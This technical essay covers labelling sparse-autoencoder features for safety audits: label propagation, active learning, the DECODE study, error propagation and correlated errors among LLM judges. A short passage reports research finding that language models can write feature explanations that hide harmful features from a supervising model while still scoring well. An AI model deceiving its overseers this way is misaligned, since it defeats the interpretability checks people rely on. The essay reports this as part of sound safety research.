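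The weights determine where the assigned label changes. If the link between C and D is a fifth as strong as the other links, the middle values become 0.875, 0.75 and 0.125, so B and C clearly get A's label and D gets E's. With a good profile, the weak links fall where the true label changes.

If the expert wrongly records A as 0, all three middle values fall to 0. The network shows no sign of the error, because five zeros in a row look consistent. Zhu and colleagues assumed that the given labels contained no errors, a limitation that *Analysis of label noise in graph-based semi-supervised learning* (2020) also notes. They suggested loosening the link between a feature and its recorded label when there is reason to doubt the label, so that the values of neighbouring features can partly override it. That would not help in this chain, because the only other label is also 0.

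Propagation can also fail when the labels are all correct but there are too few of them. Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Poisson Learning*, tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It was about 95% accurate with 16 labelled images of each digit, but about 16% accurate with one of each, when guessing would give 10%. With so few labels, the random walker takes so many steps to reach one that its starting point hardly affects which one it reaches. Nearly all images then get almost the same values, and most get the same label. Subtracting the shared value raised accuracy from 16% to 85.9%, so the small differences that remain are still informative. Their own method, Poisson learning, avoids the shared value from the start.

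A cutoff of 0.5 can cause a similar problem. When Zhu and colleagues used it to separate images of the digits 1 and 2, it labelled most of them as 1, although the two digits were equally common. The ranking of the images was still useful, and rescaling the values to match the expected share of each digit improved accuracy considerably. Similarly, a team with a trustworthy estimate that 1% of features are relevant could label the top-ranked 1% as relevant.

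The largest SAEs also need a method that uses less memory. *DynLP* (2026) notes that the memory needed for the original solution grows with the square of the number of items. For 16,384 features, this is about 270 million numbers, which an ordinary computer can hold. For 34 million features, it is more than a thousand trillion, so a program would have to keep only each feature's nearest neighbours.

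### Which features to label first

Choosing features at random works badly when relevant ones are rare. If 1% of features are relevant, a random sample of 200 contains two relevant ones on average and has a probability of $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, of containing none. If that 1% is spread evenly over five categories, the sample misses any given category 67% of the time.

How common safety-relevant features are depends on the definition. In Li and colleagues' study, a language model labelled 6.7% of features as safety-related, a rate at which 200 random features would include about 13. Shi and colleagues kept only 0.2% of theirs, and at that rate a sample of 200 would contain none about two thirds of the time. A team can find relevant features much faster by starting with those that rank highest on labelled texts, but it then needs a separate random audit sample to estimate how common relevant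 features are.

Active learning is the general name for methods in which a program chooses the items that a person should label. Many of these methods pick the items about which the classifier is least certain. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that this is right when labels are plentiful and wrong when they are few. In their simplest example, 80% of items lie in a region that is easy to learn and 20% in a region where each label teaches a tenth as much. With $m_1$ labels in the easy region and $m_2$ in the hard one, the error is

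$$E = 0.8\,e^{-m_1} + 0.2\,e^{-0.1\,m_2}$$

With two labels, putting both in the easy region gives an error of 0.31, while putting one in each region gives 0.48. With ten labels, dividing them equally is better, with an error of 0.13 compared with 0.20 for putting all ten in the easy region. The better choice changes at about five labels in this example, but nobody can predict that number for a real task.

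Hacohen and colleagues count an item as more typical the shorter its average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. Their method, TypiClust, divides the items into clusters and then picks the most typical item from each of the largest clusters that have no label yet. Without the clusters, it would pick near-copies of the same thing. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, a classifier reached 93.2% accuracy with ten labels chosen this way, using a training method that also learns from unlabelled images.

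Choosing uncertain items to label gave even worse results when Hacohen and colleagues took the uncertainty from a network trained on all the labels. This suggests that uncertain items don't do badly only because an undertrained classifier can't identify them.

The TypiClust experiments used only images, and typical items may be a poor guide to rare safety categories. TypiClust also did well on a version of CIFAR-10 with classes of unequal size, but a category that covers one feature in 500 may not contain the most typical feature of any cluster.

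Once the classifier handles typical cases, it learns more from features near its decision boundary, where a small shift in the boundary changes the predicted label. Labelling only these misses features that the classifier confidently gets wrong, which lie far from the boundary. To find some of them, a team can train two or three other kinds of classifier on the same labels and inspect the features on which they disagree with the main one.

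### DECODE

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses these three phases in order and tested it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Its labels record whether a feature has a good explanation and, if not, what went wrong. They do not record what the feature is about, so the study did not label any safety concepts.

| Category | Meaning | Source of the failure |
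|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The explanations match the passages that activate the feature | None |
| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | The SAE |
| Noisy Activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | The SAE |
| Missed Syntax | The explanations omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | The language model |
| Missed Context | The explanations omit a shared topic, field or tone | The language model |

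The categories suggest different remedies. If an explanation missed a prefix, a team can ask for a new one, but a better prompt won't produce a good explanation for a feature with no pattern.

For each feature, the system shows 20 activating passages, five from each quarter of the feature's activation range, and explanations from three language models. Each explanation has a detection score, a fuzzing score and an embedding score. The embedding score measures whether the explanation is closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to other passages.

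The system also measures how much the three explanations agree. It splits each into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. A group counts in full if all three explanations contribute to it, half if two do, and not at all if only one does. Suppose each explanation has two phrases, each worth half a point. All three mention missing things, two also mention citations, and the third mentions courts. The missing-things group gets 1.5 points, the citations group gets half of its 1 point, and the courts group gets nothing. Dividing the total of 2 points by three gives a consensus score of 0.67.

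An expert then works through three stages:

1. **Structural soundness.** The expert compares pairs of features with similar decoder directions and decides whether they split a concept arbitrarily. Features below a similarity cutoff, 0.40 by default, skip this comparison.
2. **Explanation adequacy.** The expert reads the passages and decides whether the explanations fit them. Features with an average score below a second cutoff, 0.35 by default, go straight to the third stage.
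3. **Failure attribution.** The expert decides whether the explanations missed syntax, missed context or had no pattern to find. The expert can also overturn the previous stage and call the feature well-explained.

In every stage, a support vector machine (SVM) extends the expert's labels to the items the expert did not inspect. An SVM is a classifier that separates two labelled groups with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. An item's distance from the boundary serves as the confidence in its label. The profile of a pair has 8 numbers, covering decoder similarity and activation statistics, and that of a single feature has 11, covering scores, consensus and activation statistics.

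The system first recommends typical items, 20 in each of the first two stages and 30 in the third. It then recommends the items closest to the SVM's boundary. In the last phase, it recommends items that the SVM classifies with high confidence but that a small neural network and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) classify differently.

The expert uses two charts to decide when to stop labelling. The SVM retrains after each new label, and the first chart shows what share of its predictions flipped. When this share approaches zero, further labels are making little difference. The second chart shows how many items still lie near the decision boundary. The expert then sets a confidence cutoff, and the SVM labels everything above it. For the rest, the expert can accept the SVM's best guess or, in the first two stages, a default that passes the feature on. A low flip rate is only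 limited evidence that the labels are correct, because an SVM that has seen no examples of some kind of feature can keep making the same wrong predictions about every feature of that kind.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

Three interpretability researchers, with one to three years of experience, each labelled the whole SAE alone after a half-hour tutorial. One had also worked on alignment, and another had published on features for toxicity. They made 138, 167 and 168 manual labels in 127, 112 and 132 minutes. Many of these were intermediate decisions, such as that a pair of features was sound, so only 88, 85 and 106 features got a final category by hand. The SVMs labelled the others:

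| Category | Expert 1: by hand → total | Expert 2: by hand → total | Expert 3: by hand → total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent Splitting | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |
| Well-Explained | 41 → 8,403 | 40 → 7,567 | 61 → 7,319 |
| Missed Syntax | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
| Missed Context | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |
| Noisy Activation | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |

The first expert labelled two features "Missed Context", and the SVM expanded that category to 731. If either label was a mistake or an odd case, the SVM could have mislabelled hundreds of features as a result. The same expert ended with 70 features under "Missed Syntax", while the second expert ended with 1,187. The experts' totals for the two largest categories are much closer, but they may still have disagreed on which features belong there. Kim and colleagues chose the second stage's default cutoff to make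 that stage's two outcomes roughly equal in size, which may explain some of the similarity.

An expert comparing features by hand can catch faults that don't show when each feature is read alone. The first expert compared two features that both had sensible explanations. One fired on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". The first feature seemed to fire on every word beginning with "sta" except "state", so the expert labelled the pair "Incoherent Splitting". A safety feature with the same fault could be correctly labelled "threats" and still miss every threat containing a particular word, because another feature fires on those instead.

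The second expert read the machine-written explanations before the passages, which led to mistakes. For one feature, the explanations agreed on "missing". The expert looked for that idea in the passages, found few matches and decided that the explanation needed revision. In the third stage, the expert looked more closely, found the pattern in paraphrases such as "citation omitted", and changed the label to "Well-Explained". The same thing happened with two other features. The other two experts interpreted the passages themselves first and had no such reversals. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but hiding the explanation until the annotator has read the passages takes very little effort.

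The detection, fuzzing and embedding scores had little influence on the three experts. One ignored them, another reported that they had little effect, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement because of them. This is a problem for the method, because the scores make up much of the profile that the SVM uses to predict the experts' judgements, which the experts made by reading passages. The scores may also be unstable, as van der Ben and colleagues found for other models.

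### What the scores measure

To judge the labels, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features to which at least one expert had given a final category. One author and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled these features independently, and the author settled each label after reading the language model's reasons. Neither saw the experts' labels. The results are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 of each category with equal weight, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

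| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Default cutoffs alone, with no expert | 0.36 |
| One expert, manual and propagated labels together | 0.40, 0.37, 0.41 |
| One expert, manual labels only | 0.60, 0.65, 0.63 |
| One expert, propagated labels only | 0.29, 0.23, 0.25 |
| Two experts combined | 0.53, 0.54, 0.50 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

Two hours of work by a single expert barely improved macro-F1 over the default cutoffs, but it changed the kinds of mistakes the system made. The cutoffs found only 10% of the noisy features and labelled 58% of them well-explained. With an expert, the system found 67% to 87% of the noisy features, but only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones, compared with 84% for the cutoffs. A team that wants to discard noise before an audit would therefore prefer the expert's labels.

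The whole group's higher score of 0.62 is based only on manual labels, so it can't show that propagation works with several experts. Every feature in the reference set has a manual label from at least one expert, and the combined labels use manual labels wherever they exist. The score therefore measures how well three people's manual labels match the reference, which is why it is about the same as the scores for manual labels alone. It doesn't measure how accurate the labels are for the other 16,151 features, none of which any expert had given a final category by hand.

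Kim and colleagues' breakdown supports this reading. Replacing propagated labels with manual ones produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, summed over the three experts' sessions. Majority voting added 9. The experts' agreement with each other was moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.48 to 0.66), but each pair had only 16 to 25 features in common.

The scores for single experts are also too high as estimates for the whole SAE. Each expert manually labelled between 36% and 45% of the reference set but less than 1% of all features. Almost all the labels a user would see are propagated, so the row with 0.23 to 0.29 is the relevant one.

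That row may be too pessimistic. The system chose many of the 233 features because their labels were uncertain or because classifiers disagreed about them, so propagated labels are probably better on ordinary features. The reference set can't show how much better, because it contains no random sample of features. The first expert asked for a check on a random sample of the features that the SVM had labelled with confidence.

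Kim and colleagues say that the reference labels reflect one author's interpretation of the categories and are not independent ground truth. The labels took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature, which is more than twice as long as the experts usually spent. But the author who settled them read a language model's reasons first, and could have been anchored in the same way as the second expert. The rare categories add further uncertainty. For example, "Missed Context" has only 11 features in the reference set but determines a fifth of the macro-F1.

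Kim and colleagues conclude that the labels are good enough to identify the main source of failure, which all three experts found to be noisy activations. This is plausible, but a simpler study would have answered the question more directly. If an expert labels 200 random features and 45% of them are noisy, the true share is probably within 7 percentage points of that. An expert could read that many features in about three hours and would not need to propagate labels to the rest.

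### A version for safety concepts

A team that wants to know which features concern violence or deception could keep DECODE's stages and seeding order, but would have to change the categories, annotators, profile and starting set.

Subject specialists and interpretability researchers would have to judge the passages together using a rubric for safety concepts. The first stage would remain useful, because a split such as the one between "sta" and "state" limits what we can conclude from any concept label. Kim and colleagues recommend sending doubtful features to a second expert and keeping a shared codebook with example features for each category. For safety labels, the team should write that codebook before propagating any labels, because the SVM will learn whatever boundary the first few labels imply.

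DECODE's 11 numbers would be nearly useless as a profile, because a feature for bread recipes and one for bomb recipes can have identical detection scores, consensus and activation statistics. Decoder directions and explanation embeddings would at least carry information about the subject. A more direct option is to run 50 contrastive pairs of labelled texts for each category through the model and record how strongly each feature fires on each side of the pairs. This profile would distinguish a feature for fiction about lying from one for lying in general, provided the texts included both novels and audit reports.

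The SVM in DECODE needs two or three labelled examples of each category before it can start. If a safety category covers 0.2% of features, an expert reading features at random would need to read about 1,500 to find three examples, which would take about 20 hours at the pace of DECODE's second stage. The starting set should therefore come from features that rank highly on labelled texts. It should also include near misses from the same rankings so that the SVM learns the boundary of each category.

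Most of the features the SVM flagged for a rare concept would still be irrelevant, as with probes for rare harmful texts, but the expert would have fewer features to read. Suppose 1% of the 16,384 features are relevant, and the SVM finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would then flag 942 features, including 131 of the 164 relevant ones. An expert could read all 942 in about two working days, compared with about six weeks for the whole SAE.

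## How labelling errors spread

An expert who reads all 942 flagged features can correct the SVM's false alarms, but not mistakes made before the SVM ran, such as a gap in the rubric or a seed set without audit reports. As the number of labels grows, some mistakes have less effect while others multiply.

### From the rubric to the final use

Suppose a rubric defines deception as "one party misleads another" and has no rule for fiction. An expert reads 300 features and labels 12 of them "deception", including five that, like feature 5120, fire only on fiction about lying. A classifier then extends the labels to the whole SAE and marks 240 features as "deception". If it finds neighbours of those five as readily as neighbours of the other seven, about 100 of the 240 concern fiction, and their labels are wrong for the team's purpose even though the expert followed the rubric.

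How far a mistake travels depends on where it enters:

| Where it enters | Example | Labels it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | No rule for fiction | Every expert's labels for such cases, and everything derived from them |
| Manual label | An expert misreads one page of passages | That label and those of similar features |
| Choice of seed set | No audit reports among the texts | Propagated labels for the missing kind of text |
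| Propagation | A confidence cutoff that is too low | Propagated labels only |

A single manual label can affect many others. In the five-feature chain, flipping one seed changed every other value, and DECODE's SVM expanded two manual labels to 731.

The harm also depends on how the team uses the labels. If the team misses 30 deception features and wrongly includes 30 others, its count of deception features happens to be correct. But a monitor built on the same labels lets real cases through because of the missed features and raises false alarms because of the wrong ones.

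A steering edit usually relies on a handful of features, so one wrong label can spoil it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a feature that produced a different kind of text under strong steering than its label, "AI self-disclaimer", suggested, even though the passages that activated it most strongly supported that label. Missing labels can also matter, because an edit that leaves out some of the relevant features may do very little. In the same study, suppressing one feature at a time hid the role of a group of features because the others compensated.

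### Random slips

An annotator who clicks the wrong button makes an error that has nothing to do with the content. Suppose each yes-or-no label flips with probability $e$, and a share $p$ of some group of texts truly contains threats. The recorded threats are the real ones whose labels survived plus the other texts whose labels flipped:

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e$$

If 60% of the texts on which a feature fires contain threats, compared with 40% of the rest, and each label has a probability $e$ = 20% of being flipped, the recorded shares are 56% and 44%. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, a factor of $1-2e$, or 0.6.

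The sampling error of an average of $n$ labels shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as large takes about $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many labels. If 20% of the labels are flipped, 200 labels are therefore roughly as informative as $200 \times 0.36 = 72$ clean ones. If 40% are flipped, they are as informative as about 8 clean ones.

This approximation works best when the two groups overlap heavily, as they do here. If the true shares were 95% and 5%, the 200 labels would be only as informative as about 19 clean ones, although a gap that large takes few labels to detect.

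The same factor appears in a formal guarantee. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, considers a learner that picks whichever of $H$ candidate rules disagrees least often with the labels. If one candidate is perfect, the learner's choice has a true error below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of labels reaches

$$m = \frac{2\ln(2H/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-2e)^2}$$

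For choosing among 16,384 features with a 95% probability of an error below 10%, this gives about 4,200 labels if 10% of them are flipped and 7,400 if 20% are. Real tasks usually need far fewer. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) derives bounds with the same factor and calls them loose. The ratio between the two label counts is more informative than either count.

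Random flips leave the best answer unchanged. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows this for a classifier built from an average of the labelled examples. Flipping each label with probability $e$ scales that average by $1-2e$ without changing its direction, so with unlimited data the classifier makes the same predictions as it would from clean labels. The random flips in Kantamneni and colleagues' noise test were thus a mild kind of error.

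Flips in the test labels make a classifier look worse than it is. If a classifier is 95% accurate and 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, the classifier and the labels agree when both are right ($0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$) and when both are wrong ($0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$), so the classifier appears 86% accurate. A perfect classifier would appear 90% accurate, and a 90% accurate one would appear 82% accurate. The scores are too low but, on average, in the right order, and Diochnos proves that this holds for any flip rate below one half.

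### One-sided errors and rare categories

Annotators seldom mistake threats for irrelevant features as often as they make the opposite mistake. Someone who has just read 200 irrelevant features will probably be quick to call the next one irrelevant too. If the true share of threats is $p$, and annotators miss a share $m$ of them but never label an irrelevant feature as a threat, the recorded share is $(1-m)p$.

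Suppose annotators miss 30% of threats. A classifier that predicts "threat" whenever the recorded labels make a threat more likely than not now needs a true probability above $0.5/0.7$, or about 71%. It will wrongly classify texts with a probability between 50% and 71% as non-threats, however many labels it is trained on. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) contrasts this with random noise, for which training on more of the noisy labels is typically enough.

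Missed features also tend to stay missed, because nobody rereads the ones marked as irrelevant. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) relays a report of a feature labelled "Portuguese events" whose removal made the model less capable of cyberattacks. A team that searched its labels for "hacking" would not have found this feature.

Errors in the other direction do most damage when the category is rare. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of irrelevant features that get the label by mistake, then

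$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

If 1% of features are relevant, a labeller with 90% recall that also flags 2% of irrelevant features has a precision of $0.009/(0.009+0.0198)$, or 31%. Among 16,384 features, it would flag about 147 relevant ones and 324 irrelevant ones.

Overall accuracy does not reflect this low precision. These labels are 97.9% accurate, but labelling every feature irrelevant would be 99% accurate. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.1%, a twentieth of its current value.

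A team that counted the flagged features would report 471 safety features when there are 164. Training the next classifier on the flagged features could also do harm. The new classifier may ignore most of the 324 errors if they are spread across many unrelated subjects, but if most of them are about one subject, such as spy novels, it will learn to flag that subject.

Counts can go wrong in this way even when machine labels improve a classifier. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of bias against homeless people, used GPT-4.1 to label about 48,000 texts and trained a small model on the result. The small model's macro-F1 rose to 0.35, from 0.25 with human labels alone. But it inherited GPT-4.1's biases, and its prevalence estimates differed from those in the human-labelled reference set. The study recommends continuing to check such counts against human labels.

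### Errors that annotators share

If three annotators each make independent errors 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time ($3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3$). But if all three follow a rubric with no rule for fiction, they all mislabel every feature involving fiction. Voting doesn't correct these shared errors, and the annotators' near-perfect agreement makes the labels look more accurate than they are.

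Even a few labelling errors can be serious if they all affect the same kind of text. In a set of 1,000 texts, for example, 50 might be fiction about lying. If 5% of all labels (50) are flipped at random, two or three of the fiction labels will be wrong, and a classifier can still learn the right rule for fiction from the rest. If the 50 wrong labels are all on the fiction texts, the classifier will learn the wrong rule, and adding more labels from the same annotators will reinforce the error.

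Diochnos presents an extreme version, in which an adversary replaces a share of the examples with text and labels of its choosing. No learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ if the adversary controls a share of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ or more. For an error of 5%, that share is about 4.8%. By contrast, a learner can tolerate any rate of random flips below 50% if it has enough labels. The adversary succeeds by finding two rules that differ on only 5% of cases and putting all its wrong labels on those cases, so that wrong labels are as common there as right ones.

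Language models that write feature explanations can deliberately mislabel features. Lermen and colleagues found that models could describe harmful features in ways that hid the harm from a supervising model and still earned good explanation scores.

Shared errors without any intent to deceive are a more ordinary problem, and they are common among language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured them on pairs of answers in which the judge has to pick the better one. They converted the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

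$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The main panel had ten judges, made by running five small open models with two prompts each. The correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would.

Stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A majority vote therefore gained much less than it should have:

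| Test set | Average accuracy of the three | Majority vote, if independent | Majority vote, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 71% | 80% | 68% |

On the safety data, the vote did worse than the average judge. But part of the correlation between the judges' errors may come from the reference labels. If a reference label is wrong, three good judges who all answer correctly appear to share an error. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference labels at random and saw little change in the correlation, but they used the panel of weaker judges, who make so many errors of their own that a few wrong reference labels hardly affect it.

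It is unclear whether choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found about as many between models from different companies. Mixing strong and weak models looks more promising. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was 0.07 on RewardBench. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges.

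A rubric can cause some of these shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when told to watch for the scope and negation that the decision model may read too literally. Possible causes include unstated conventions in the rubrics, literal reading and similar training, but the study could not separate them. If the cause is a convention that human raters know but the rubric omits, adding it to the rubric would be an easy fix.

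### When the explainer and the scorer fail together

Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores can expose a careless explanation, but not one whose mistake the scorer would also make. The explainer and the scorer are often the same model. In most of their experiments, van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash both to write the explanations and to score them. When they had GPT-4o-mini write the explanations instead, most of the variation in detection scores still came from stable differences between features (75% in one model and 85% in the other). The study measured only consistency, so it does not show whether the two explainers were both right about these features or wrong in the same way.

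The explainer and the scorer also work from the same kind of text. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives the explainer passages of web text on which the feature fires, most of them strongly. It then gives the scorer 14 passages from the same source: two of the strongest, two drawn in proportion to strength, and ten drawn at random. As with the feature for "stop", random passages would seldom show that an explanation is too broad, so "deception" would probably get a perfect score as an explanation of feature 5120.

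A scorer's task may also be too easy to reveal a fault in an explanation. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that was explained as responding to web addresses that contain a query. The explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer only had to recognise a link, but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which parts of the address activated the feature.

Sometimes the correct answers are predictable without any explanation of the feature. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The activating passages are 17 tokens long and centre on the token where the feature fires most strongly, so the correct marks nearly always include the ninth token and the wrong ones hardly ever do.

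A rule that only checks for a mark on the ninth token reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on activating passages and on other passages) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the website's code. With randomly placed wrong marks, the rule still reached 0.880.

Only a few test items could show whether the language models relied on this shortcut, and those items gave no sign of it. A small scorer that Chen trained on the same passages is more worrying, because a version trained without explanations reached 83% of its score. A team that trains its own scorer could therefore get one that rates wrong explanations highly.

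### Retraining on predicted labels

A classifier can also reinforce its own errors when it trains on labels it assigned in an earlier round. Suppose a probe gives a scene from a spy novel a 0.7 probability of being a real threat, and the team rounds this to a label of 1. Retraining then raises the score in proportion to the difference between label and score, which is 0.3. After a round or two the score might be 0.9, and only a manual label on a similar scene would lower it.

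The rounding causes this. If the team instead labelled 70% of such scenes as 1 and the rest as 0, the average push would be $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7$, or zero.

Researchers usually call this problem confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, demonstrated it by training an image network on CIFAR-10, using labels for 500 images and the network's own predictions for the rest. They kept the predictions as probabilities, but a term in the training objective pushed each one towards a single class, which has much the same effect as rounding. During training, the network assigned higher probabilities to its wrong predictions.

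The network's error was 52%. Only about one image in each training batch of 100 had a real label, so the network's own guesses dominated the training. Two changes helped:

| Training method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels, no safeguards | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 really labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Blending pairs of images and their labels | 32.1% | 7.2% |
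| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The safeguards mattered far more with 500 labels than with 4,000. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that the bias was more severe with fewer labels, and that improving the machine's labels early in training gave better results. These findings suggest that a team with a small seed set could benefit from giving the manual labels extra weight in every round and checking the earliest propagated labels most carefully.

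Retraining can make a model's most confident answers less accurate even when its overall accuracy barely changes. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a small language model answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers and repeated this five times. Its accuracy on a separate test fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it grew more confident, and its accuracy on the 20% of test questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. A labelling loop would accept these answers without a check. The size of the drop is uncertain because it is based on only 120 questions, but a related measure that gives more weight to confident answers fell in all three repetitions of the experiment.

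Sumit and colleagues traced most of the growing confidence to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a sampling rule that dropped unlikely words. With both removed, the model's confidence in the answers it generated stayed level over the five rounds, though they ran this only once. In another single run, training on only the more confident half of the answers made the overconfidence worse, which suggests that loops that accept only confident labels could have the same problem.

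Accepting only confident labels also yields few examples of difficult cases, even when the labels are correct. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), a classifier of cloud photographs accepted its own labels above a confidence of 0.95, and 95% to 98% of them were right. But most were for images it already classified well, and few were for the groups it confused, such as mixed skies. A probe for deception would similarly collect thousands of obvious lies and very few of the borderline cases it needs.

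### When the validation set has the same errors

A validation set, a group of labelled items kept out of training, can reveal such problems only if its labels are free of the same mistakes. Suppose a validation set has 200 texts, including 30 pieces of fiction that the annotators wrongly labelled "deception". A probe that has learned this mistake could score 100%, while a probe that classifies the fiction correctly would score at most 85%. With random labelling errors, the better probe would still score higher on average, but this shared error would lead the team to choose the worse one.

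The same can happen when every label is correct. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to recognise harmful requests related to biological weapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, 2024). Among the SAE features the classifiers relied on, they often found one that fired on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or a style of heading. This feature had a large negative weight, so it counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless.

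Formatting has no bearing on whether a request is dangerous. But the feature fired on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic datasets, and a strong majority of its activity was on harmless prompts. This was a confound, like the news writing that separated crime reports from recipes, and relabelling would not have fixed it. Someone discovered it by reading the passages behind the weight, which looked suspicious.

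Bricken and colleagues then removed the feature and retrained the classifier. It performed worse on the three synthetic datasets where formatting correlated with harmlessness, and about the same on a dataset called "human". A team that had only those three synthetic datasets for validation would have put the feature back.

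## Measuring and correcting labelling errors

Reading the passages exposed the formatting feature, but nobody can do that for every label. A team therefore has to prevent the errors it can foresee and estimate how many others remain.

### Preventing errors

The RVL-CDIP dataset contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, each labelled with one of 16 categories such as letter, memo or invoice. It was released without a rubric defining these categories. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) wrote definitions, checked every page against them and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong. The error rate was only 1.5% for résumés, which are hard to confuse with anything else, but 31.3% for letters. Of the letters that got a new category, 84% became memos. Some of these "errors" may only reflect a different idea of what a letter is, but a sentence on how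 letters differ from memos would have settled the question at the start.

A rubric for features needs the same kind of sentence, plus anchor examples that show where each category ends. For the category "depicts deception", it might include these:

| The feature fires on | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Con artists in novels and in court reports | Depicts deception | Someone misleads another person on purpose |
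| Lies in fiction, but not in reports | Depicts deception, with the note "fiction only" | A monitor should not rely on this feature |
| People who are sincerely mistaken | Not safety-relevant | Nobody intends to mislead |
| The word "false" in school quizzes | Not safety-relevant | Nobody misleads anyone |
| Some lies and some honest errors, with no clear pattern | Unsure | A second expert decides |

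In their review, Larson and Leach labelled 402 of the 40,000 test-set pages "unsure". They found a correct category for only 15,366 of the roughly 42,000 mislabelled pages, so a rubric should tell annotators what to do when no category fits.

Annotators should interpret the passages before they see a machine-written explanation, because one of DECODE's experts was misled by reading the explanations first. The team should also record who or what assigned each label and under which version of the rubric. If the team later adds a rule for fiction, it can find the manual labels that predate the rule and the labels propagated from them.

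### Several annotators per feature

If three annotators each make independent errors 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. With five annotators, this falls to 5.8%. But annotation then costs three or five times as much as with one annotator. Repeated annotation is most worthwhile for labels that affect many others, such as those on the two or three seed examples of a rare category.

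Majority voting helps less when annotators make the same errors. Suppose each annotator errs 20% of the time, but half of those errors are on features that the rubric leads everyone to mislabel, and the rest are independent. A majority vote of three annotators is then wrong 13.1% of the time, and adding more annotators cannot bring the error below 10%.

Language models on a panel share errors much more often. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely more than the best single model (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The formula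 for the equivalent number of independent judges gives 2.2 for this panel.

Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would provide as much information as 5.8 independent ones on the same items. The estimate is approximate because it treats the annotators as interchangeable, but it suggests that a second person adds more information than a second model.

Shared errors also make statistics look too precise. Hossain and colleagues calculated that treating their ten judges' votes as independent understates the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85. A confidence interval that assumes independence is therefore about 40% too narrow.

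### Estimating each annotator's error rates

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, although one may be cautious and another quick to see threats. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating each annotator's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls it one of the most influential models for combining labels.

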